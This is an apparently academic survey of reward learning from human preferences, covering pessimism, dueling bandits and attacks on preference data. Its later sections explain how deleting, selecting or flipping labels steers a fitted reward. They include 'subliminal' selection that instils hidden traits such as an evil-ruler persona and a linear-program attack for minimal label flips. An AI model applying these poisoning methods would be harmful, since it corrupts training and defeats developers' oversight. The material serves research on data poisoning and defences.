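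A pessimistic policy scores each response by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. If $v$ is the feature vector of a reference response and $u = \phi(x,y) - v$, the score is

$$u^\top\hat\theta - b\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u},$$

where $M = \sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ and $b$ comes from the error bound of Zhu and colleagues. The square root is the uncertainty in the table, with the plain response as the reference. The penalty on the fuller response shrinks as $m$ grows, while the penalty on the padded response stays at $b$. If $b$ is large enough to outweigh the padded response's misleading fitted reward, the policy will pick the fuller response once $m$ is large enough.

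To see why this works in general, score whole policies by averaging $\phi(x,y)$ over prompts. With high probability the set of plausible parameters contains $\theta^*$, so no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its score, which is at least the score of the best policy $\pi^*$. The score of $\pi^*$ falls short of its true value by at most twice its own penalty, so the loss is at most

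$$2b\sqrt{\bar u^\top M^{-1}\bar u}, \qquad \bar u = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big] - v.$$

The data therefore need to cover only the average difference between the best policy's responses and the reference, a condition called single-policy coverage. A greedy policy needs broader coverage, because the fit may overestimate the value of any candidate policy that the data cover poorly. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

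This does not contradict Chen and Tan's impossibility result, which concerns success under every possible parameter. If the dataset had no $(0,1)$ comparison, the problem would be inconsistent. A pessimistic policy would still find the fuller response under $\theta^* = (2,-1)$, but it would miss the best response, the padded one, under $(-1,2)$.

The reference matters because labels give information only about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing the responses gives no information about the weight on the first feature, which they share, so without a reference the penalty on either response can be arbitrarily large. Using one of the responses as the reference cancels the shared feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

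The penalty can also be too large. In the example above, setting $C = 1$ in the error bound, with 95 percent confidence, gives $b \approx 1{,}250$, so the policy would choose the plain response until $m$ reached about 1.6 million. With a penalty of two large-sample standard errors, the policy favours the fuller response after only about 20 comparisons and still rejects the padded one.

Full pessimism is hard to compute for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty InstructGPT's training used for drifting from the original model serves a similar purpose. They connect the failure of greedy policies to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training raises the fitted reward. Gao and colleagues observed this pattern in 2022.

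Pessimism limits the damage an adversary can do by choosing the comparisons, as long as the labels are honest. If the reference response is always available, the policy does no worse than the reference with high probability, because the reference has a score of zero. But the adversary can still keep the policy from choosing good responses. For example, a concise response with features $(1,-1)$ would have a true reward of 3, but if no comparison covers its direction, a pessimistic policy chooses the fuller response, with a reward of 1.

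### Prompts that an adversary chooses one at a time

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner does not start with a fixed dataset. In each round it sees a prompt with a set of candidate responses, chooses two of them, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and receives a label saying which one the labeller prefers. An adversary may choose the prompts and candidates after seeing everything that has happened so far, but the labels are honest. Let $\mathrm{loss}_t(y)$ be the amount by which the true reward of response $y$ falls short of the best candidate's in round $t$. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds adds up the average loss of the two chosen responses:

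$$R_T = \frac12\sum_{t=1}^T \big(\mathrm{loss}_t(a_t) + \mathrm{loss}_t(b_t)\big).$$

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, mainly study corrupted labels, but their result also covers honest ones. It makes no assumption about how the prompts arise. The regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest value that $\sigma'$ can take. The average regret per round therefore falls like $1/\sqrt T$ however the adversary chooses the prompts. The factor $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially with the limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$, but a second algorithm, designed for the logistic link, replaces it with $B^{1.5}$. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, also reach $d\sqrt T$ with changing prompts. Their learner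 draws two parameters at random, favouring those that fit the labels well and promise high rewards, and plays the best response under each.

An earlier algorithm by Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, shows most simply where such bounds come from. Let

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} z_sz_s^\top, \qquad w_t(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1}z}.$$

The width $w_t(z)$ measures how unfamiliar a difference is. With high probability, the error in any fitted gap is at most $\eta\,w_t(z)$, where $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt d/\kappa$. The learner drops any candidate whose fitted reward is lower than another's by more than this bound, then compares the two remaining candidates whose difference has the largest width.

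The best response is never eliminated. Any other remaining response has a fitted reward at most $\eta w_t$ below that of the best response, and the fitted gap differs from the true gap by at most $\eta w_t$, so its true reward is at most $2\eta w_t$ lower. Since the learner compares the pair with the largest width, the regret in round $t$ is at most $2\eta\,w_t(z_t)$. The last step is to bound the sum of the widths.

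The elliptical potential lemma does this for any sequence of differences, including one an adversary chose. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for analysing linear bandits. The proof below follows the usual argument, which *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) sets out. For simplicity, let $\lambda = 1$ and every $z_t$ have length at most 1, and write $w_t$ for $w_t(z_t)$.

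1. Adding $z_t$ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by a factor that depends on the width: $\det V_{t+1} = (1 + w_t^2)\det V_t$. An unfamiliar difference raises the determinant a lot, and a familiar one hardly changes it.
2. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives $\sum_t \log(1+w_t^2) = \log\det V_{T+1}$, because $\det V_1 = 1$.
3. The determinant can't grow quickly. Each round adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues, which starts at $d$. For a given sum, their product is largest when they are all equal, so $\det V_{T+1} \le (1+T/d)^d$.
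4. No width exceeds 1, and $\log(1+x) \ge x/2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Hence $\sum_t w_t^2 \le 2d\log(1+T/d)$.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_t w_t \le \sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}$.

Multiplying by $2\eta$ gives the regret bound. With two features and 10,000 rounds, the squared widths sum to at most 34 and the average width is at most 0.058, while the width in the first round can be 1. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) proves a more general version by tracking the eigenvalues one by one. It cites a 2019 result by Li, Wang and Zhou showing that the dependence on $T$ is the best possible.

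Saha and Gopalan assume that the candidate sets are independent draws from one distribution. They need this so that an opening phase of random comparisons makes $V_t$ invertible. An adversary could prevent that by offering the same difference every time. Adding $\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible from the start, and Di and colleagues include the corresponding penalty in their fit.

A related lemma counts the surprises directly. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that the width exceeds 1 in at most

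$$\frac{2d}{\log 2}\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda\log 2}\right)$$

rounds. With $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, that is 28 rounds, even if the adversary has a million to work with. Each such round at least doubles the determinant of the matrix built from the surprising differences alone, and a handful of short vectors can't support many doublings.

### Low regret without recovery

None of this requires the learner to recover $\theta^*$. Suppose the adversary always offers two candidates that differ by $(1,1)$. The learner soon finds that the longer, more accurate response is better, plays it as both $a_t$ and $b_t$, and has no further regret. But $V_t$ has grown only in the direction $(1,1)$, so the width of $(1,-1)$ is the same as before the first label, and the learner cannot use the labels to distinguish $(2,-1)$ from $(-1,2)$, even after a million rounds.

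If the adversary then switches to candidates that differ by $(0,1)$, the learner may choose the padded response for a while. The regret bound still holds because labels on the new difference soon correct the mistake. But the bound limits only total regret. The adversary chooses when to introduce new differences, and a mistake on a trivial prompt counts as much as an equally large one on an important prompt.

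Low regret can prevent recovery of the parameter even without an adversary. When one response is clearly best, zero regret requires playing it twice, but then $z = 0$ and the label carries no information. Comparing it with a worse response would be informative but would add regret.

In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) build a learner that effectively applies the test for harmless ambiguity in every round. It keeps the set of preference functions that are still plausible. If they all rank the same response best for the current prompt, the learner plays that response without requesting a label. Otherwise, it requests a comparison between two responses that are each ranked best by at least one plausible function.

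Sekhari and colleagues let an adversary choose the prompts. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between the best response and any other, across all prompts, and let $D$ be the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier results never settle the next one. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of candidates, the regret is at most of order $\min(\sqrt T, D/\Delta)$, and the learner asks for at most $\min(T, D^2/\Delta^2)$ labels. When $\Delta$ is large, the learner stops asking early and leaves many parameters in its plausible set. With the adversary who always offers $(1,1)$, it stops once it is confident that the weights have a positive sum, without measuring that sum precisely.

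*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also distinguishes acting well from identifying the reward, in the setting of learning from demonstrations. An agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and whenever it acts suboptimally, the person shows it the best behaviour. The paper bounds the total number of times this happens with no assumptions about the tasks, but its algorithm for identifying the reward requires the agent to choose the tasks.

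### When deployment moves

Each of these guarantees covers particular prompts and responses. Pessimism protects a policy on the prompt distribution that the developer used to score it. If the prompts change, $\bar u$ changes too, and the loss can be large when the best responses now differ from the reference in a direction the data barely cover. The regret bounds assume that the developer keeps collecting labels. If the developer stops after the million rounds with $(1,1)$ and deploys the model on pairs that differ by $(0,1)$, the model may choose wrongly every time, with no new labels to correct it.

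An environment can also change in ways that the features of the training data do not reveal. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and demonstrations determine only its average reward, which is 1. The rewards for X and Y could be 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. If X becomes 90 percent likely after deployment, the average is 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any data source that leaves this kind of ambiguity, we can pick any average reward for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and some reward function will produce it while fitting the training environment perfectly.

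Comparisons of the outcomes themselves avoid this problem if the labels have logistic noise. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited labels on all pairs of possible trajectory fragments, which are short sequences of states and actions, determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the training environment. These labels give no information about transitions that are impossible there, so if one becomes possible in deployment, the learner's defaults determine its reward.

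## Choosing which honestly labelled comparisons are kept

Here the adversary can only delete comparisons from an honestly labelled dataset. What the adversary can achieve depends on whether they use a comparison's label to decide whether to keep it, and on whether the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

### Selection by features and selection by label

Suppose the model is correct and the adversary chooses which comparisons to keep by looking only at the features of the two responses. Each remaining label still follows $\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$, because the adversary would have made the same decision whichever response had won. If the remaining differences span the space, the fit still converges to $\theta^*$ as the number of labels grows without limit. The adversary can also use another model's prediction of the label, as long as it doesn't use the actual label. Such selection can make a direction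 impossible or hard to estimate, but it can't change the limit of an identified fit.

Now suppose a comparison with difference $z$ survives with probability $a(z)$ if the first response won and $b(z)$ if it lost. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds among the survivors are

$$\log\frac{a(z)\,\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)}{b(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)\big)} = z^\top\theta^* + \log\frac{a(z)}{b(z)}.$$

If some vector $c$ satisfies $\log(a(z)/b(z)) = z^\top c$ for every compared $z$, the surviving labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with parameter $\theta^* + c$. The fit then estimates $\theta^* + c$, and it matches the surviving labels as well as the original fit matched the original ones. An adversary with target $\theta'$ therefore sets $c = \theta' - \theta^*$. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, so the adversary discards the fewest comparisons by setting the larger of the two to 1 for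 each $z$.

To move the running example from $(2,-1)$ to $(-1,2)$, the adversary needs $c = (-3,3)$. On pairs with $z = (1,1)$ the shift is 0, so the adversary keeps every comparison. On pairs with $z = (1,-1)$ the shift is $-6$, so the adversary keeps every loss by the first response and a fraction $e^{-6}$, or 0.25 percent, of its wins. Out of 10,000 such comparisons, the first response wins about 9,526 and loses 474. The adversary keeps 24 of the wins and all the losses, about 5 percent of the total, and the second response wins 95 percent of the comparisons kept.

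In general, lowering a gap from $g$ to $g'$ leaves a share $(1+e^{g'})/(1+e^g)$ of the comparisons. For a complete reversal, from $g$ to $-g$, the share is $e^{-g}$.

| True gap | Gap after selection | Share of the first response's wins kept | Share of all comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-1$ | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | $-3$ | 0.25% | 5% |
| 5 | $-5$ | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Strong preferences are hard to reverse because the adversary can only keep labels that somebody gave, and few labels go against a strong preference. If labellers never erred, no label would favour the worse option, and selecting comparisons by label would give the adversary no more power than selecting them by features. The adversary therefore relies on the same labelling noise that lets a developer measure the size of a reward gap.

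Ordinary filters select by label too. Some developers use an existing reward model to choose which labelled pairs to keep, as was done for Skywork-Reward-V2. Suppose an idealised filter keeps each label with the probability that an existing model, with parameter $\theta_f$, assigns to it. Then $a(z) = \sigma(z^\top\theta_f)$ and $b(z) = 1 - \sigma(z^\top\theta_f)$, so the shift is $z^\top\theta_f$ and the fit goes to $\theta^* + \theta_f$. If the existing model is perfect, $\theta_f = \theta^*$ and the filter doubles every weight. If instead $\theta^* = (2,-1)$ and $\theta_f = (-1,2)$, the fit goes to $(1,1)$, which rewards length.

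Dropping weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022, has a milder effect. Suppose a labeller's felt difference between two responses is the reward gap plus logistic noise, and the developer keeps a comparison only if the felt difference exceeds 1 in either direction. In the running example, the log-odds rise from 1 to 1.43 on $(1,1)$ and from 3 to 3.89 on $(1,-1)$, which moves the fit to about $(2.66,-1.23)$. Most of the change is in scale, but the extra length that labellers appear willing to accept for one unit of accuracy also rises slightly, from 2 to 2.17 units.

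### A few deletions can change a ranking

Steering a parameter a long way takes many deletions, but swapping two items that are almost tied may take very few. The large-sample formula for the fit gives the effect of each one. Deleting comparison $i$ changes the fitted parameter by about

$$-\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\big(a_i - \sigma(z_i^\top\hat\theta)\big)\,z_i,$$

where $a_i$ is again the label. The effect is largest for upsets, where the prediction error is close to 1. An adversary can compute this quantity for every comparison, sort, and delete from the top.

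Deletions chosen this way all push in the same direction, whereas sampling errors largely cancel. Suppose two items have a gap of 1 and labellers have compared them 100 times. Deleting about six of the 27 losses, or 6 percent of the data, raises the fitted gap by one standard error. With 10,000 comparisons, raising it by one standard error requires deleting about 61 losses, or 0.6 percent of the data. The standard error shrinks as a dataset grows, and so does the fraction an adversary must delete to move the estimate by one standard error.

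In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to public leaderboards that rank language models with a Bradley–Terry model. They used the approximation to find influential votes, then deleted those votes and refitted the model exactly. On Chatbot Arena, deleting two of 57,477 human votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

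| Dataset | Votes or matches deleted to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language-model judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
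| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These figures are upper limits, since the search can miss a smaller set that would also work. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Dataset size alone would explain little of the difference. Chatbot Arena has 17 times as many human votes, which by the square-root rule would make the required share about four times smaller, but the observed share is almost 800 times smaller. The gap between the top two models' scores matters more, and Huang and colleagues find that pairs with closer scores are easier to swap.

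Swapping two nearly equal models in a ranking does little harm if a developer only wants a good model, since either would serve about as well. The swap matters more when a higher rank brings a reward, as first place on a public leaderboard does.

### When no parameter fits every label

Selection by features was harmless above because one parameter reproduced every label probability. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for this when rewards may be any function of prompt and response. Let $P(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a comparison drawn from the dataset has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

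$$h(x,y')\,P(x,y,y') = h(x,y)\,P(x,y',y)$$

for every compared pair. In other words, the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ must equal the ratio of $h(x,y)$ to $h(x,y')$, and the reward is $\log h$. The condition also shows which kinds of selection by label preserve the Bradley–Terry form. If the original preferences had it, the survivors have it exactly when $a/b$ can also be written as such a ratio, and the linear shift is a special case.

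Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the winners and losers for each prompt come from two independent distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then $\log(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x))$, up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, any preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can represent could have come from such a process. If a developer takes every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anybody which is better, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but the reward measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a response. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the labels express anyone's judgement.

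A linear reward must meet a further condition, that $\log h$ is a weighted sum of the features, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. When it fails, the fit is a compromise. Write $m(z)$ for the share of comparisons with difference $z$, and suppose the probability $\omega(z)$ that labellers prefer the first response depends only on $z$. With unlimited labels, the fit then minimises the weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence in Pukdee and colleagues' theorem:

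$$\sum_z m(z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(z)\,\big\|\,\sigma(z^\top\theta)\big).$$

Selection by features changes only the weights $m(z)$. If some parameter makes every divergence zero, the weights don't matter as long as the span condition holds. If no parameter does this, whoever sets the weights decides which mismatches count most.

Suppose labellers like a little extra detail but dislike padding. Between two equally accurate responses, they prefer one that is one unit longer with probability 0.73, and one that is three units longer with probability 0.27. The differences are $(0,1)$ and $(0,3)$, and the log-odds are 1 and $-1$. No single length weight $w$ fits both. If the rest of the dataset compares responses of equal length, $w$ solves

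$$m_1\big(\sigma(1) - \sigma(w)\big) + 3m_3\big(\sigma(-1) - \sigma(3w)\big) = 0,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_3$ are the shares of the two kinds of comparison.

| Comparisons kept, $(0,1)$ to $(0,3)$ | Fitted length weight |
|---|---|
| Only $(0,3)$ | $-0.33$ |
| 1 to 1 | $-0.19$ |
| 3 to 1 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Only $(0,1)$ | 1 |

If a dataset starts with equal numbers of each kind of comparison, an adversary can turn a penalty on length into a reward for length by deleting eight of every nine $(0,3)$ comparisons, without looking at any labels.

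When only one weight is fitted, the result always lies between the values that the separate comparisons imply, here $-0.33$ and 1. Selection can move the result much further when there are two or more weights. Suppose an accuracy weight of 2 and a length weight of $-1$ describe the labellers perfectly except on pairs with $z = (1,1.1)$, where the log-odds are 1.2 instead of 0.9, so labellers prefer the first response 77 percent of the time instead of 71 percent. An adversary keeps only the pairs with $z = (1,1)$ and $z = (1,1.1)$. The two fitted weights must then sum to 1, and the accuracy weight plus 1.1 times the length weight must equal 1.2, so the only solution is $(-1,2)$.

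The adversary reaches the same target as in the earlier example, but every label is honest, the differences span the plane, and the adversary chose which comparisons to keep without using the labels. The two differences are nearly parallel, so a small departure from the model causes a large error in the weights. The adversary must know where the model fails and by how much, and needs enough labels that random error doesn't obscure the effect. Real preferences surely depart from a linear reward somewhere, so the guarantee for selection by features is fragile when the remaining comparisons cover some direction thinly.

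### Pairs built from the best of several responses

Many developers select comparisons without intending to steer when they build preference pairs. They sample $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward the Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always picks correctly and that no two responses tie.

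They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a fresh draw instead of the same batch. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the sampling distribution with a reward no higher than that of $y$. The best of $N$ draws is $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, where $F^-$ counts only strictly lower rewards. Winners and losers are now independent, so the fitted reward is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. When each single response is rare, this comes to

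$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a fresh batch of $N$, the fitted reward is approximately

$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Both formulas rank responses correctly, but the sampling procedure determines the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, if one response is better than 90 percent of samples and another is better than half, best-against-worst pairs give a gap of 6.6 for $N = 4$ and 15.4 for $N = 8$, regardless of how much the labellers care about the difference.

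The choice of candidates also matters. Pukdee and colleagues show that the gap between two responses grows with the share of the sampling distribution that falls between them. If the better response beats only 55 percent of samples, the gap for $N = 4$ falls from 6.6 to 0.6. Someone who controls the sampling distribution can therefore widen or narrow a gap, and so change the policy that RLHF produces, but can't reverse the gap in this setting. This limit depends on an unrestricted reward class. A linear reward may be unable to represent the correct order, in which case the fit is again a compromise.

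In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one, picked either at random or as the worst of the batch. The chosen response then always has the higher reward, as with noiseless labels, so an unrestricted fit has no finite solution. If the rejected response is instead a fresh draw, it has the higher reward in about one pair out of $N+1$, and these reversed pairs keep the fit finite. For a bounded, convex class of rewards, Pukdee and colleagues show that the gaps approach those of the simplified versions as $N$ grows. The mean squared difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the worst of the batch.

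A larger $N$ widens the gaps but concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses, so the dataset contains less information about those in the middle. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap but generating responses is expensive.

### Selecting comparisons for a hidden behaviour

An adversary may want to change something that no named feature measures, such as the language a model answers in. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced a way to do this by keeping part of an existing preference dataset. They describe the target behaviour with a system prompt $s$, a standing instruction such as "You really love owls." A language model, the teacher, then scores every comparison. For a prompt $p$ with preferred response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the score is

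$$\log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p, s]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p, s]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p]}.$$

Logit-linear selection scores each comparison by how much an instruction raises a teacher model's odds of writing the preferred response instead of the rejected one. It keeps the comparisons with the highest scores and trains another model, the student, on them with DPO. The student never receives the instruction.

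The method rests on a hypothesis about how language models assign probabilities. Imagine a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and response, whose entries are log-probabilities. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that this enormous table has approximately low rank, so that

$$\log\Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \psi(p,r)^\top\varphi(s)$$

for vectors with about 10,000 entries. Golowich, Liu and Shetty tested the idea on a range of language models in 2025. They found that the error falls as a power of the number of entries, and that the structure is absent from an untrained network and emerges during pre-training.

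Under this hypothesis the score is $v^\top z$, which is linear in the feature difference $z = \psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-)$. Here $v = \varphi(s) - \varphi(\varnothing)$ is the change that the instruction makes, and $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. The score is therefore the component of $z$ along a chosen direction $v$ in parameter space.

Most comparisons have nothing to do with owls, so their scores are small, but the scores add up when many comparisons are kept. Suppose the feature differences are random vectors of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the adversary keeps the 25,000 of 250,000 comparisons that align best with $v$. A typical kept vector makes an angle of 89 degrees with $v$, so it looks unrelated to the target. When all the kept vectors are summed, their components along $v$ add up to about 440, while the remaining components point in random directions and mostly cancel,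 leaving a length of about 160. The sum therefore makes an angle of about 20 degrees with $v$. DPO's first step from the reference policy follows this sum, because every implicit gap starts at zero and every prediction error is one half.

This is selection by label, because swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of the score. A comparison with a high score is kept only because the labeller chose the response that the instruction favours. Keeping every comparison with a large score of either sign would be selection by features, which would not change the limit under a correct linear model. Since every kept comparison has $v^\top z > 0$, the kept data are separated, and an unpenalised linear fit has no finite solution. A penalised fit is a sum of the kept differences with positive weights, so it has a positive component along $v$.

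Shetty (2026) states the formal guarantee in a lecture on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. It assumes that the teacher is close to the student's starting model and that fine-tuning leaves one of the two sets of vectors fixed. Under these assumptions, any approximate minimiser of the DPO loss on the selected comparisons shifts its log-probabilities, and this shift has at least a constant correlation with the one the instruction would have caused. This is steering in a weaker sense than the exact move to $\theta^* + c$, because it doesn't place the fit at a particular parameter.

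Shetty describes experiments on Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants. The team scored it with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, kept the top tenth, and removed comparisons directly related to the target. They tested three kinds of behaviour:

- mentioning a particular animal, after removing every comparison that mentioned it;
- answering in a particular language, with only English comparisons in the training data;
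- adopting the persona of an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity.

The trained students showed all three kinds of behaviour without any instruction. One student's answer about household budgets included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.

The effect also carries over to students other than the teacher. In lecture notes on the same work, Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this by assuming that different language models share roughly the same vectors $\psi(p,r)$, so a comparison that points towards a behaviour in one model does so in others. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, replicated the transfer with a small teacher, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They kept 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 comparisons to induce either flattery or misalignment, and trained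 the teacher and four other models on them, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The selected comparisons raised the targeted trait above its level both before training and after training on a random subset. (Hu and colleagues could often recover a description of the trait from the selected data, which gives developers a possible check.)

The method does not work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied it to delta learning data, in which a stronger model writes the preferred response and a weaker one writes the rejected response. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring comparisons raised sycophancy by less than 3 percent compared with training on a random 25,000. With gentler training settings, there was no difference.

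The summation argument may explain this, though nobody has tested it. All the feature differences in such data may share a component that distinguishes strong from weak models, and a shared component does not cancel when the differences are summed. If it made up a tenth of each difference in the example above, it would add up to 2,500, compared with 440 along $v$, and the sum would point about 80 degrees away from the target. Aden-Ali and colleagues make a similar point about datasets of single demonstrations, whose examples already tend to align with one behaviour. They expect selection to work better on preference data because the differences cover more directions.

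Training settings also matter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as both teacher and student and tried to make the student write about owls. They selected comparisons from four public datasets, where 42 to 48 percent had positive scores. The original labels therefore had little to do with owls and, if anything, leaned slightly against them. Before this training, 0.5 percent of the model's stories included owls.

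On two of these datasets, Feng and colleagues varied DPO's penalty strength $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.02$ or below, students either barely acquired the preference or stopped writing coherently. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the effect, but raising it further to 0.64 undid some or all of the gain. When the preference transferred, it was stronger in students trained with low-rank adapters, which limit each weight matrix's update to a few directions, than in students whose weights could all change freely.

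Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple changes, and that a preference for owls is a simple change. This fits the summation argument. A student with plenty of freedom can fit each comparison separately, while a constrained student has to rely on directions that many comparisons share, and the selection has made $v$ one of them. A developer therefore can't count on a strong penalty or a small adapter as a defence against selected data, even though both limit how much the student can change.

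## Changing labels on a fixed set of comparisons

In this section, the prompts and responses are fixed, and the adversary changes some of the labels, as a dishonest annotator could. Unlike an adversary who can only delete comparisons, this one is not limited to labels that people actually gave. The number of changes needed to reach a target depends on the fact that very different sets of labels can produce exactly the same logistic regression fit.

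### Different labels, same fit

Let the label rate $q_i$ be the share of labels on comparison $i$ that favour the first response. With one label per comparison, $q_i$ is 0 or 1. If all comparisons have the same number of labels, the log-likelihood from the first section is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i z_i\Big)^{\!\top}\theta \;-\; \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{z_i^\top\theta}\big).$$

The second sum doesn't involve the labels. The labels therefore affect the fit only through the vector $\sum_i q_i z_i$, and the first-order condition sets this vector equal to the model's prediction of it:

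$$\sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i \sigma(z_i^\top\hat\theta)\, z_i.$$

Two sets of label rates with the same sum give the same likelihood at every $\theta$, so they give the same penalised fit and the same gradient descent path.

Take three comparisons with $z = (1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Raising the first two label rates by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 changes the sum by

$$0.1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) - 0.1\,(1,1) = (0,0).$$

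With $\theta^* = (2,-1)$, the honest rates are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.73, and the altered rates are 0.98, 0.37 and 0.63. With 1,000 labels per comparison, 300 labels have changed, but the fit is still $(2,-1)$.

The altered rates no longer follow a linear Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds on the first two comparisons should add up to the log-odds on the third, but the three values are 3.9, $-0.5$ and 0.5. Anyone with many labels per comparison could notice this mismatch, but one label per comparison is not enough to observe the rates directly.

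The equivalence is specific to the logistic link. With most other links, such as the normal distribution function, the first-order condition weights each error by a factor that depends on $\theta$, so label sets that agree at one value of $\theta$ generally disagree at others.

### The cheapest way to reach a target

Earlier work, such as *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), studied attacks on preference labels experimentally. Kusaka and colleagues ask for the minimum number of label flips an attack needs. Their adversary is an annotator who sees the whole labelled dataset and wants the victim's policy, after RLHF or DPO, to match a target policy. The target policy must be optimal for some reward that the victim's model can represent, so the problem reduces to steering the fitted parameter to a target value $\theta'$.

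The obvious attack changes every label rate to $q'_i = \sigma(z_i^\top\theta')$, the rate that the target predicts. But any other changes $\delta_i$ that move the sum by the same amount would work equally well. The cheapest attack therefore solves

$$\min_\delta \sum_i |\delta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \delta_i z_i = \sum_i (q'_i - q_i)\, z_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i + \delta_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If a different norm measures the cost, the problem is still convex.

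Kusaka and colleagues assume that the problem is consistent in Chen and Tan's sense, so the labels determine the reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt. This held for every language-model feature matrix in their experiments. The assumption helps the adversary, because false labels then determine every gap just as true ones would.

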